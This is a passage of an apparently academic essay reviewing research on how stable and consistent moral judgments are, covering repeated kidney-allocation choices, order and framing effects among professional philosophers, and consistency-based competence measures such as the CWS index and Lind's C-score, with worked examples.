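Two sessions can show that a person changed her answer, but not which answer she usually gives. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, therefore ran ten sessions over two weeks. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, based on facts such as how many years of life each would gain. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six of the pairs appeared in every session with the patients and facts in a different order.

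The larger of the two experiments analyzed data from 52 people. On three pairs that nearly everyone judged the same way, participants made their usual choice at least 99 percent of the time, compared with 86 to 88 percent on three contested pairs. Only five people made their usual choice every time. A score of 86 percent is worse than it sounds, because someone who makes her usual choice that often gives matching answers on two random occasions only about three times in four. The score also can't fall below 50 percent, and someone answering by coin toss would average about 59 percent over 20 showings of a pair, or 75 percent over two.

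Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. The software asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 percent of the time. On contested pairs, they also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. The best predictor of a change was how close the call was. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact, and on contested pairs, people wavered more when those weights made the two patients nearly equal (r = .43). Some of these people may have been indifferent, in which case choosing either patient was consistent with their views. But a developer most needs steady answers on close calls, because they show where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

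The team also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Models of the same person in different sessions made the same prediction on about 80 percent of all possible pairs, only a little more than the 73 percent for models of different people. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the models of different people were fitted to all their sessions and so had more data. A simulated judge who followed one fixed rule gives a better standard. Its session models agreed on 89 percent of pairs, so roughly half the disagreement between a real person's sessions came from the fitting.

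Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney test with 404 people who completed three to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Participants departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Choosing at random over that many showings would give a rate of 34 to 38 percent, so the rate on the hardest pairs was more than half what chance would produce.

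Keswani and colleagues then tested how unstable answers affect AI models trained on them. They split people at the median on the steadiness of their answers and, separately, of the models fitted to their sessions. Two kinds of model trained on one person's choices had error rates 11 to 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the less steady half on both measures than for steadier participants. The gap was largest in comparison with the 147 people who were steady on both. GPT-2, an older language model, showed a gap of 5 points after training on everyone's pooled answers, but it predicted every group less accurately than the other models did.

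Part of this gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict random variation in people's answers. But pure noise should cause as many errors two days after training as a week after. For the least steady group, errors grew over time in three of the four sessions the researchers trained on, so something besides noise was probably changing, though it need not have been anyone's considered view. The researchers also found that people with steady answers came to rely more on the fact they already treated as most important. Either fatigue or a half-formed view becoming settled could cause this. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow legitimate changes and ignore arbitrary ones, and they conclude that people's choices alone aren't enough to tell the two apart.

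### A better reason or a coin toss

Suppose Alice, Ben and Clara each judge the same 100 cases in three sessions, two weeks apart. After the first session, Alice reads an argument that convinces her that consent matters more than she had thought, and she permanently changes 20 verdicts. Ben has no view on 40 cases and in effect tosses a coin each time, so about 20 of his answers differ between any two sessions. Clara never reconsiders anything.

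| | First and second sessions agree | Second and third agree | First and third agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Ben | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Clara | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Alice and Ben have the same score after two sessions, and the counting argument gives both a minimum error rate of 10 percent. But if Alice's argument is sound, all the errors it exposed are in her first session, and someone about to rely on her should care about her later verdicts.

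A third session makes it possible to estimate how many changes of verdict were noise and how many were considered. Suppose a judge has a fixed probability p of calling a case permissible each time she sees it. The probability that she switches in the second session and switches back in the third is p(1 − p)p + (1 − p)p(1 − p), which equals p(1 − p), and the probability that she switches and stays is the same. Judges should therefore reverse half of their changes in the third session if the changes are noise, and hardly any if they are considered. If they reverse a share f of the changes, roughly 1 − 2f of the changes were lasting.

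Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited their participants back for a third session, and 241 gave usable answers. People who had switched sides between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of switching again as people who had not, and the researchers concluded that changes did not generally persist. That conclusion seems too strong. Since 12 percent of ratings switched sides between the second and third sessions, a fivefold difference in odds implies that about a third of the earlier switchers switched again. This is a rough estimate, because the published figure comes from a model that adjusts for differences between people and dilemmas. If all the changes had been noise, half of them should have reversed, so perhaps a third were lasting.

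Evidence over longer periods also suggests that most weekly changes don't last. *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide* followed students through four years of college and found a correlation of .53 between their moral decisions at the start and at the end. If most weekly changes were permanent, they would accumulate, and decisions made 200 weeks apart would bear little resemblance to each other. This comparison is only suggestive, because the college study measured different decisions than the week-to-week research did and used a statistical method that removes some of the noise.

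A lasting change may still be a bad one. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 dilemmas alone and then, a week later, discuss each one with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. People moved toward their chatbot's outlook, and most of the shift remained two weeks later, when they judged the dilemmas alone again. The researchers take this as a sign that people had absorbed the arguments. But each person had heard the case for only one side, and that side was assigned at random. On a three-session test, these people would look like Alice.

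The direction of the changes is further evidence, because noise should turn "wrong" into "permissible" about as often as the reverse. If all 20 of Alice's changes go the same way, the odds against this happening by chance are about 500,000 to one. Her changes should also occur only in cases that involve consent, while Ben's will be scattered across all kinds of cases.

Changes in judgment can also make people more consistent. In *Fallible but improvable*, this happened even among people who simply judged the same cases again one at a time. Purely random changes would have left their inconsistency scores about the same. They judged the cases twice within a single short experiment, so some may have noticed that two cases were alike and matched their ratings. People who openly recognized an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but some reduced theirs without recognizing it.

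The tester could also ask Alice why she changed her mind. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's third session, 16 percent of participants said they had changed their minds about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. Some of them had not changed any rating, and the rest made only 19 percent of the switches between the first two sessions. The researchers acknowledge that people's reports about their own reasoning are often wrong. People can easily give reasons for views they never held, as participants did when they defended reversed opinions on a trick clipboard.

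Asking people for their reasons can also change their verdicts. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes experiments by Ng, Luke and Gawronski in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms. The tester should therefore collect all the verdicts first and ask for reasons afterwards. The tester can then treat Alice's explanation as a principle and check it against new cases.

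None of this shows a fault in Clara. Rawls made stability one of the conditions on considered judgments, but a person can meet that condition by refusing to think. Clara's verdicts may also be stable just because she feels strongly about them. People tend to keep an attitude under direct challenge when they see a moral basis for it (Luttrell and Togans 2020, *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*). To tell Clara from a judge who reconsidered every case and found no reason to change, the tester has to give her one. Between sessions, the tester could add a fact that Clara has called decisive, for instance that the person who would die has volunteered, and see whether her verdict changes.

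## Whether professional ethicists are more consistent than other people

Ethicists spend years learning to spot contradictions, and most of them know the dilemmas that psychologists use. If consistency is a sign of moral competence, ethicists should be more consistent than other people. If they are, their training might not be the cause, since consistent people may be more likely to take up philosophy.

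A finding of no difference would be harder to interpret. Ethicists may be better judges, in which case consistency is a poor signal of competence. Or consistency may be a good signal, and training in ethics may not improve moral judgment. The test cases may also be unsuitable, perhaps because they are so strange that hardly anyone has settled views about them. A small study can also miss a real difference, so the interpretation depends on how large a difference the study could have detected.

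### The expertise defence

Philosophers began comparing ethicists with other people because of a dispute about philosophical method. They often reject a moral theory because it conflicts with an intuitive verdict on an imaginary case, but experiments had shown that ordinary people's verdicts on such cases shift with wording and order. Some philosophers replied that the experimenters had tested the wrong people, a reply known as the expertise defence. On this view, undergraduates' inconsistent verdicts on trolley problems are no more reason to distrust ethicists than the public's poor intuitions about infinite series are to distrust mathematicians.

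Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, point out that the defence requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better, meaning less influenced by irrelevant factors. Critics doubt that they are, because philosophers, unlike chess players, rarely get clear feedback on their mistakes.

Rini's *How not to test for philosophical expertise* distinguishes having better intuitions from making better use of them. An ethicist might waver as much as anyone else but know which of her judgments are unstable and keep them out of her theories. Presenting cases to her in different orders would reveal the wavering but not this skill. Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* notes that a comparison with other professions can make moral expertise plausible without naming any specific ability, such as resistance to bias. That protects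 the expertise defence from experiments, but it also removes the reason to expect ethicists to do well on a consistency test.

### Switch, then Push

An order effect occurs when the order of the cases changes a verdict. Researchers often use the two trolley cases that Lombrozo compared: diverting the boxcar onto one person (Switch) and pushing a heavy man into its path (Push).

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave such pairs of cases to people with no graduate degree, academics in other subjects, and philosophers with graduate degrees, mostly from highly ranked departments. They published the results as Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Schwitzgebel (2011) reported on his blog how many people gave Switch and Push the same rating:

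| Group | Switch came first | Push came first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graduate degree | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
| Academics in other subjects | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| The 91 with a philosophy PhD and a specialization or competence in ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance, so the table doesn't show that ethicists are worse than other people, but nothing in it suggests that they are better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman got similar results for pairs about moral luck (a drunk driver who hits a tree or a girl) and about acts and omissions (snatching away a drowning person's life vest or failing to offer one).

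The order of the cases mostly affects judgments of Switch. People who see Push first tend to call it bad and then call Switch similarly bad. People who see Switch first often accept it, but few go on to accept Push. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspect that a wish to be consistent partly explains this. If so, someone who condemns both acts after seeing Push first is making her answers fit together, and a tester who showed everyone the cases in that order would score her as fully consistent. The tester could detect the effect of order only by comparing her with people who saw Switch first.

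At the end of the questionnaire, the researchers asked whether using one person's death as a means to saving several is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing a death as a side effect of saving several. Answering "worse" endorses the doctrine of double effect, which would justify condemning Push and accepting Switch. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62 percent of the philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who had seen Push first (p = .02). The researchers had also varied the order of the moral luck cases. When both pairs came in the order that encourages unequal ratings, 70 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28 percent when both came in the opposite order. Among the ethics PhDs, the figures were 62 and 29 percent.

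Schwitzgebel concludes that the philosophers' skill lay less in applying principles consistently than in finding principles to justify verdicts that other factors had produced. The non-philosophers' answers about double effect did not shift to match their verdicts, perhaps because they didn't see the connection. A test of whether people's principles agree with their verdicts could therefore favor the philosophers, because they had adjusted their principles to fit verdicts that depended on the order of the cases. The philosophers' views shifted in the same way on a principle about moral luck, but only the non-philosophers' views shifted on one about acts and omissions.

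### Time to think and claims of expertise

In their next experiment, reported in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 philosophers, 94 percent of them with PhDs, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. They avoided departments they had contacted for the earlier study. They asked half the participants to consider the arguments on both sides of each case and how they would respond if it were varied or described differently, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. The median time spent on the first case doubled, from 49 to 98 seconds.

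Every participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop. In Drop, the bystander pulls a lever that drops a man into the boxcar's path. Ratings of Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Ratings of Push and Drop changed much less with order. When Switch came first, 24 percent of participants rated it the same as Push, compared with 45 percent when Push came first. For Drop, the figures were 46 and 70 percent.

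The researchers found no significant difference between the philosophers' order effects and the other academics', and the forced delay didn't reduce the effects. Putting Push first changed the odds of equal ratings from 24:76 to 45:55, a factor of about 2.6. The researchers report a 95 percent chance of detecting a difference of a certain size, but for the comparison between groups, this factor would have to be about 2.3 times as large in one group as in the other. The philosophers' effect tended to be smaller (p = .08), with a factor of about 2 compared with about 3 for the other academics. The results count strongly against the idea that philosophers are immune to order effects, but they are compatible with a moderate advantage.

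Everyone also answered two problems modeled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, one worded in terms of people saved and the other in terms of deaths. On the first problem they saw, 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording mentioned deaths and 32 percent when it mentioned people saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 percent, so the philosophers' gap was larger, though not significantly.

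These results also count against the suggestion that the framing effect arises because people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If that were the cause, the wording should have had the same influence on the second problem as on the first. Instead, people's second answers moved toward the option that the first wording had encouraged. Philosophers who know the research on framing presumably also know that the numbers are exact.

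Seventy-seven percent of the philosophers said they were familiar with trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, 40 percent said they already had stable opinions on them, and 20 percent said they were experts. None of these groups showed smaller order effects than other philosophers. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share who rated the two trolley cases equally rose from 26 percent when Switch came first to 56 percent when it came second. Among the remaining philosophers, it rose from 42 to 52 percent. The specialists' larger shift was not quite significant (p = .06) and was one of eleven such comparisons, so it is weak evidence that specializing makes people less consistent. The study also had less power to detect differences between subgroups than between philosophers and other academics.

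The shift in principles did not recur. 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first and 62 percent after seeing it second, and the confidence interval for the difference excludes the 16-point shift found in 2012. But many participants had seen Drop instead of Push, or had to wait before answering. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones and didn't know about earlier research of this kind, too few to confirm or refute the original result. So the evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts is much better than the evidence that it affects their principles.

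### "You" or Jim

Tobia and colleagues varied who performs the act. They recruited philosophers at a conference in 2011 and gave 62 of them a story by Bernard Williams. A captain is about to execute twenty villagers but offers to free the rest if a visitor shoots one of them. The visitor was "you" in one version and "Jim" in the other. Of the philosophers, 36 percent said that "you" were morally obliged to shoot, but only 9 percent said this of Jim. Among 40 undergraduates the difference was reversed, as 19 percent said this of "you" and 53 percent of Jim.

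Tobia and colleagues then gave 49 philosophers the trolley case in which earlier researchers had found undergraduates more willing to let John throw the switch than to do it themselves. The philosophers again showed the opposite pattern, with 89 percent saying that "you" may throw it and 64 percent saying that John may. The philosophers might have thought that they had better motives than Jim or John, but Tobia and colleagues reply that anyone defending them on this ground would have to show both that philosophers believe this and that it is true.

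The reversal probably isn't real. About 30 philosophers read each version of the villager story, so the gap amounts to roughly eight people. Schwitzgebel (2012) described an unpublished pilot study with a similar hostage story, in which about 200 philosophers read each version. Their average ratings on the seven-point scale were 3.9 for the version about "you" and 4.2 for the version about a character called Nancy, a difference that was not significant. Thousands of people without graduate degrees gave both versions the same average rating.

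Philosophers did appear more consistent when the scenario varied whether "you" or a stranger would die. Non-philosophers judged the killing more favorably when the victim was "you", while philosophers rated the two versions about the same. Schwitzgebel calls these findings preliminary and did not see the same pattern in some other cases. The non-philosophers may also have been reasonable to treat the versions differently, since a person can consent to her own sacrifice but not to a stranger's.

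### Ethicists on five tests

Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann published the study with Carl and the shark in 2022 and summarized it on Daily Nous. They gave moral philosophers and lay people five cases, always in the same order. Some participants saw all five in the wording expected to increase agreement with a moral claim, and the others saw them in the wording expected to reduce it. "Weak" in the table means that the effect was statistically significant only by a one-sided test, which is a looser standard.

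| Test | What changed | Effect on lay people | Effect on moral philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Whether the question about Carl mentions people saved or killed | Yes | No |
| Prospect | Gains or losses, as in the disease problem | Yes | Yes |
| Accounting | How people mentally group gains and losses | Weak | Weak |
| Perspective | Whether the person acting is the participant or someone else | No | No |
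| Decoy | An extra option that makes another look better | Weak | Weak |

Across the five cases, the wording influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for lay people, but the difference between the groups was not significant. On Focus and Prospect, the wording influenced philosophers less. Wiegmann, replying to Schwitzgebel below the post, said that the researchers had not adjusted these two comparisons for the number of tests. The difference on Prospect (p = .006) would remain significant after multiplying by five (p = .03), but the one on Focus would not. The Prospect result conflicts with the 2015 study, in which the wording influenced philosophers slightly more than other academics. Schwitzgebel wondered whether chance or some difference in the materials or participants explained this.

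Horvath and Wiegmann say that the philosophers had an advantage in some cases, but they call this "cold comfort" for the expertise defence because nobody could have predicted which cases by reflection alone. They add that the gap was nothing like the one between experts and beginners in chess or mathematics. They think the difference between "you" and other people was probably not a real effect in either group.

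In 2020, Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer reported that irrelevant options influence moral philosophers too. For example, if an ethicist prefers turning the trolley to doing nothing, adding an option she thinks worse than both should not make her prefer doing nothing. This principle is less secure than the one against order effects, because someone who thinks, like Temkin, that an option's merits can depend on what we compare it with might defend some of these changes.

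### Whether an order effect is a mistake

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood argue that order effects need not be irrational, because judging one case may teach people something about the next. Suppose our rater accepts Switch, then sees Push and realizes that she cares more about not killing than she had thought. She would now condemn Switch, but she has already answered. If she had seen Push first, she would have condemned both, so the order changes her answers even though she responds sensibly to what she learns.

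Horne and Livengood call this updating, and keep the term "genuine ordering effects" for differences that remain after people have seen all the cases. By then, our rater has the same information in either order, so she should reach the same conclusions. Horne and Livengood also point out that order can be evidence. For example, a smile that turns into a frown means something different from the reverse. Perception also shows order effects, so if we rejected every source of belief that shows them, we would have to distrust perception too.

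Schwitzgebel accepts that most studies of novices do not rule out learning. He doubts that learning explains the philosophers' results, because a brief questionnaire was unlikely to teach experts anything that would justify changing their view of such famous cases. He agrees that small or rare order effects would be harmless, but says that the shifts he and Cushman found were about 10 to 20 percentage points and appeared in every type of case they tried. He also argues that the question about double effect came after all the cases, so it meets Horne and Livengood's own standard for a genuine ordering effect. However, the effect on this question is the one that did not recur in 2015, which weakens his reply.

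Like Alice's changes of mind about consent, an order effect is evidence of error even if people have learned something, but it isn't evidence that anyone reasoned badly. A person's last verdict on a case also isn't always her best-informed one. Her last verdict on Switch reflects the comparison with Push only if she gave it after considering Push. A tester could separate learning from noise by letting people revise all their answers at the end. Any differences that remained would be hard to explain as learning.

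### Philosophers who should remember their answers

Rini also suggests, in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, that philosophers and lay people may be doing different tasks. She imagines asking Peter Singer whether it is consistent to save a child drowning in front of you but give nothing to relieve global poverty. Singer has written about this for decades, so he could recall his answer without working it out. Philosophers who know the trolley problem should likewise remember their view of it, and the order in which they see the cases shouldn't change that memory.

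Rini considers four reasons why the participants' verdicts were nevertheless unstable. The participants may not have been philosophers, or they may have rushed. They may never have formed a verdict on these cases, or they may have formed verdicts that change from one occasion to the next. Rini favors a mixture of the last two. If so, the instability does no harm as long as philosophers know about it and don't build theories on those verdicts. She contrasts such verdicts with Rawls's considered judgments, which exclude fleeting or uncertain reactions. In 1951 Rawls also excluded all verdicts on hypothetical cases, though he later dropped that requirement.

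Schwitzgebel replies that he and Cushman recruited the philosophers mainly through their department chairs, and that participants in the first study typically spent 34 to 40 seconds on a case, which is long enough to think about a short scenario. In the 2015 study, partly to meet Rini's criticism, they asked participants whether their opinions were stable. The order of the cases affected those who said yes just as much, so he concludes that philosophers mostly don't know which of their views are stable.

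Rini isn't convinced by these self-reports. People may dislike describing their professional opinions as unstable, and out of context the word may not mean to them what it means in this debate. She would test philosophers on the intuitions they use in their own work and believe to be reliable. That would be a fairer test of the expertise defence, but nobody could run it by giving the same two cases to a large sample. Schwitzgebel himself guesses that philosophers who have published several articles on trolley problems would have stable judgments about them.

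### What the comparison supports

The evidence shows that a doctorate in philosophy doesn't make people resistant to the order and wording of standard dilemmas. Ethicists may still have a modest advantage, either overall or on particular biases. But a company that hires them to judge AI outputs can't assume they will be more consistent than other educated people, and should test them in the same way.

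Ethicists may still be better than others at moral judgment. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research showing that philosophers do unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test and that philosophy graduate students are better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments. These abilities might help ethicists with problems that require careful reasoning, even if they don't help with a brief trolley story. The *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* mentions a survey of 273 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, in which consequentialists endorsed harming one person to save others more often than deontologists or virtue ethicists did. Their theories therefore partly match their judgments, although such a survey can't show which came first.

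As McGrath noted, philosophers' disagreements also show that some of them are wrong. If the question about double effect has one right answer, either about 40 percent or about 60 percent of the philosophers in the 2015 study got it wrong, depending on which answer is right. Making each of them perfectly consistent would not reduce that number.

The comparisons are between groups, and a commenter on Schwitzgebel's post asked whether philosophers with stable judgments could rely on their own verdicts. Schwitzgebel answers that even a 20 percent chance of instability is worrying when an argument depends on several verdicts in a row. The stable philosophers could rely on their verdicts if they knew who they were, but philosophers who claimed stable views or expertise showed order effects like everyone else's. An employer would therefore have to identify the stable ones by giving each candidate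 many cases, in different orders and on different days.

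## Scores that turn consistency into a measure of competence

A judge who answers "wrong" to every question is perfectly consistent. His verdicts don't change with wording, order or time, and they all fit his principle that everything is wrong. He would score better on tests of framing, order and repetition than the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited. But he would be useless as an adviser, because nobody could learn anything about a case by asking him.

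A score for competence therefore has to reward both consistency and discrimination, in the statistical sense of giving different verdicts to cases that differ. A judge can easily be consistent by treating every case alike, or vary her verdicts by rating at random. To be consistent and also discriminate, she must respond to something in each case and respond to it the same way next time. Researchers have built two scores on this idea, one for professionals in general and one for moral judgment.

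### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau introduced the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They named it partly after the statistician William Cochran, who had independently proposed a similar ratio. They wanted a way to assess doctors, auditors and other professionals when nobody knows the right answers, and they defined the index as

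CWS = discrimination / inconsistency.

When the judge gives numerical ratings, discrimination is the variance between cases, and inconsistency is the variance between repeated ratings of the same case. Suppose the judge rates how wrong three acts are, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and rates them again two weeks later.

| Act | First rating | Second rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a white lie about a present | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
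| Breaking a promise to help a friend move | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Robbing a pensioner | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |

The average of all six ratings is 5.33. The squared distances of the three acts' averages from 5.33 add up to 8.03 + 0.11 + 10.03 = 18.17. The variance between cases is this sum multiplied by 2, because she rated each act twice, and divided by 2, which is one less than the number of acts, so it is also 18.17. For the variance within cases, four ratings are half a point from the average for their own act and two are exactly on it, so the squared distances add up to 1. Dividing by 3, because each of the three pairs of ratings contains one independent difference, gives 0.333. The index is the variance between cases divided by the variance within cases, or 18.17/0.333 = 54.5.

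A judge whose ratings had nothing to do with the cases would typically score around 1. If her random ratings followed a bell curve, she would reach 54.5 on only three acts about once in 230 attempts. But small changes in the ratings can change the score a lot. If our rater had given the robbery 8 both times, her score would have been 91, and if she had given the broken promise 5 and then 6, it would have been 36.

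When a judge rates every case twice, CWS can be converted into a steadier figure, the intraclass correlation, which is a standard measure of how closely repeated ratings agree. The formula is (CWS − 1)/(CWS + 1), which turns scores of 36, 54.5 and 91 into .95, .96 and .98. Psychologists use this correlation to report reliability, so CWS is a measure of a judge's reliability with no upper limit. A judge can be highly reliable and still be wrong, like the kitchen scale that always shows 100 grams too much.

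The index can also overrate a judge who calls everything wrong. If he gives every act a 9, both variances are zero and he has no score. But if he rates 100 acts, giving 99 of them a 9 and a white lie an 8, and repeats these ratings exactly two weeks later, his inconsistency is zero and his discrimination is slightly above zero, so his index is infinite. Testers can guard against this by reporting both variances alongside the ratio.

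Suppose another judge has our rater's views in reverse. He gives the white lie 8 and 7, the broken promise 5 and 5, and the robbery 2 and 1. Each of his ratings is 10 minus hers, so the distances are the same and his index is also 54.5. The same was true of contradictions between paired verdicts, where a good judge and her reverse had identical scores. The problem is larger with ratings, because the index doesn't depend on which act received which pair of ratings. The three pairs can be assigned to the three acts in six ways, all of which give 54.5, and with 20 acts there are about 2.4 billion billion ways.

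As with paired verdicts, including a few acts whose order hardly anyone disputes would expose the judge whose ranking is reversed, but not a judge who goes wrong only where people disagree about the order.

### Where researchers could check the index

*Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) describes earlier evidence that the index tracks skill. Experts in medicine, auditing and personnel selection scored higher than novices. Professional ergonomists judging patients' risk of arm and shoulder disorders scored higher than students and than other professionals who make such judgments. In simulated air traffic control, scores fell as the researchers added aircraft. Scores also rose with training and kept rising after measures such as the number of accidents had stopped improving.

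These results assume that the researchers already knew who the experts were and which tasks were harder. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and call it unavoidable in the early stages of research. They also needed knowledge of the task to decide what to measure. In the air traffic studies, they eventually settled on the time aircraft took to pass through a sector. In ethics, the credentials problem prevents researchers from comparing experts with novices.

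Weiss and colleagues therefore tried the index on two tasks with known answers. In one, 20 students added and multiplied two- or three-digit numbers in their heads. They saw each problem twice, for three seconds each time (five for multiplication). The researchers ranked the students by average error and by the index, which they calculated without using the correct answers, and the two rankings correlated at .46. In the other task, 12 experienced golfers each made 42 putts at a taped cross 1.2 to 1.5 meters away. The researchers calculated the index only from how far the ball travelled, and the resulting ranking correlated at .68 with the ranking by accuracy.

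Both correlations are statistically significant but imprecise. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0 and .75 for arithmetic and between about .2 and .9 for putting. The index also did not closely track the difficulty of the arithmetic problems. For example, one of the best students scored 16.8 on the easiest additions and 15.6 on the hardest multiplications.

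One rival measure, how close each person came to the group's average answer, matched accuracy better than the index did, with correlations of .70 for arithmetic and .89 for putting. This works when a group's errors mostly cancel out. As Weiss and colleagues note, people can also agree on poor answers, and agreement with a group is an external test. Another measure, used only for arithmetic, was how well a student's answers fit the structure of addition or multiplication. Its correlation with accuracy was only .05, because nearly everyone's answers fit, even those of students who were far off. In the war dilemma, too, most people's trade-offs satisfied the axiom of consistent choice, whatever value they put on a civilian's life.

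The index did well partly because participants in these tasks shared a correct idea of the goal and differed mainly in how much their responses scattered around it, which is what the index measures. Nobody thinks that 18 + 15 is more than 96 + 98, and golfers know that a more distant target needs a harder stroke. Weiss and colleagues point out that their participants were trying to be accurate, and that an accurate person must discriminate and be consistent. In a moral dispute, people may differ over the goal, and a rater who thinks animal suffering counts for nothing could still have very little scatter.

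The index has also failed to track expertise at least once in a task where the goal was clear. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009), in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather-related flying scenarios. Index scores were unrelated to flight experience and did not differ significantly among the three groups. The qualified pilots discriminated most between the scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent. A ratio can hide this difference, which is another reason to report its two parts separately.

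Pauley and colleagues suspected that people were remembering their earlier ratings, so they ran a second study, with qualified pilots only, that added a task meant to reduce reliance on memory. This time, the more experienced pilots tended to have higher scores, and the researchers concluded that the new procedure was more valid. They may be right, since memory also inflates repeat agreement in moral tests. But they judged the procedure by whether its results matched flight experience, and Weiss and colleagues warn that treating experience as expertise is risky. Without an independent measure of skill, we can't tell whether the first procedure was faulty or experienced pilots are no better at this task.

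Weiss and colleagues call the index "necessary but not sufficient", meaning that someone who does a task well will score high, but a high score doesn't guarantee that she did it correctly. The index "can be fooled" by a judge who responds consistently to an irrelevant feature. For example, a judge who rated killings entirely by the race of the victim would discriminate between cases consistently. *Who's the Best?* (2014), a later paper on the index, compares a judge to a measuring instrument, which should have discrimination, consistency and validity. The index combines the first two. Validity "requires ground truth and is usually difficult to establish".

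Even the claim that a high score is necessary for competence needs qualifying when the judgments are moral. A good judge would score low on a set of acts that were all about equally wrong, because there would be little to discriminate. Alice, who changed 20 verdicts after reading a sound argument about consent, would score lower than if she had ignored it. Weiss and colleagues allow for changes like hers when they say that users of the index must be willing to assume that ratings from different occasions are comparable.

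### The Moral Competence Test

The CWS index rewards a judge for responding to any feature of the cases, relevant or not. The German psychologist Georg Lind built a test that rewards responding to one feature, the moral quality of arguments. He took his account of moral quality from the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who asked people about dilemmas, such as whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug, and sorted their reasons into six stages. Kohlberg thought that people move through the stages in a fixed order and that the reasoning at each stage is more adequate than at the one before.

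One story in Lind's test is about workers who break into their firm's offices to find evidence that managers have been listening in on the staff. The arguments in this table illustrate the stages but do not come from the test.

| Stage | What the reason appeals to | An argument for the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punishment and obedience | The workers were unlikely to be caught |
| 2 | Self-interest and fair exchange | They had more to gain than to lose |
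| 3 | The approval of people close to them | Their colleagues would think well of them |
| 4 | Law and social order | Firms must obey the law like everyone else |
| 5 | Agreed procedures and basic rights | The staff never consented to losing their privacy |
| 6 | Universal ethical principles | Nobody should treat people merely as tools |

Lind (2021), in *Making Human Traits Visible, Objectively and Validly, through Experimentally Designed Questionnaires*, counts people as morally competent if they can settle conflicts through reasoning and discussion based on moral principles, without violence, deceit or submission to others. His test measures the narrower skill of rating arguments by their moral quality rather than by whether one agrees with their conclusions.

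Participants read two stories. The second is about a doctor who ends a dying patient's life at her request. After each story, they say whether the main character's decision was right, and then rate six arguments for the decision and six against it, from −4 (reject) to +4 (accept). Each side has one argument from each stage, so there are 24 arguments in all: six stages, two sides and two stories. Lind takes the total variation in a person's 24 ratings and calculates what share of it the stage of the arguments accounts for:

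C = 100 × (variation between the averages for the six stages) / (total variation).

This C-score runs from 0 to 100. *From Donders’ Dilemma to Objective Internal Assessment* (Lind, 2017) illustrates it with two invented people. Both give the highest rating to a stage 6 argument on their own side, so this rating alone can't distinguish them. One also gives high ratings to the weak arguments on her side, while the other gives a high rating to the stage 6 argument against her position. The next table works through five such raters, assuming that they respond to both stories in the same way.

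| How the rater judges | Ratings of arguments on her side, stages 1 to 6 | Ratings of arguments on the other side, stages 1 to 6 | C-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By moral quality | −4, −2, −1, 1, 2, 4 | −4, −2, −1, 1, 2, 4 | 100 |
| By agreement | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | −4, −4, −4, −4, −4, −4 | 0 |
| Mostly by agreement | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | −3, −3, −2, −2, −1, −1 | 14 |
| By moral quality, in reverse | 4, 2, 1, −1, −2, −4 | 4, 2, 1, −1, −2, −4 | 100 |
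| Indifferent, except for a slight liking for stage 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100 |

The rater in the third row is a less extreme case. For each story, her ratings differ from the overall average by 2 points because of the argument's side and by up to 1 point because of its stage. The squared distances due to side add up to 12 × 4 = 48 and those due to stage add up to 8, so stage accounts for 8/56, or 14 percent, of the total. She notices quality, but she still rates every argument on her own side above every argument on the other.

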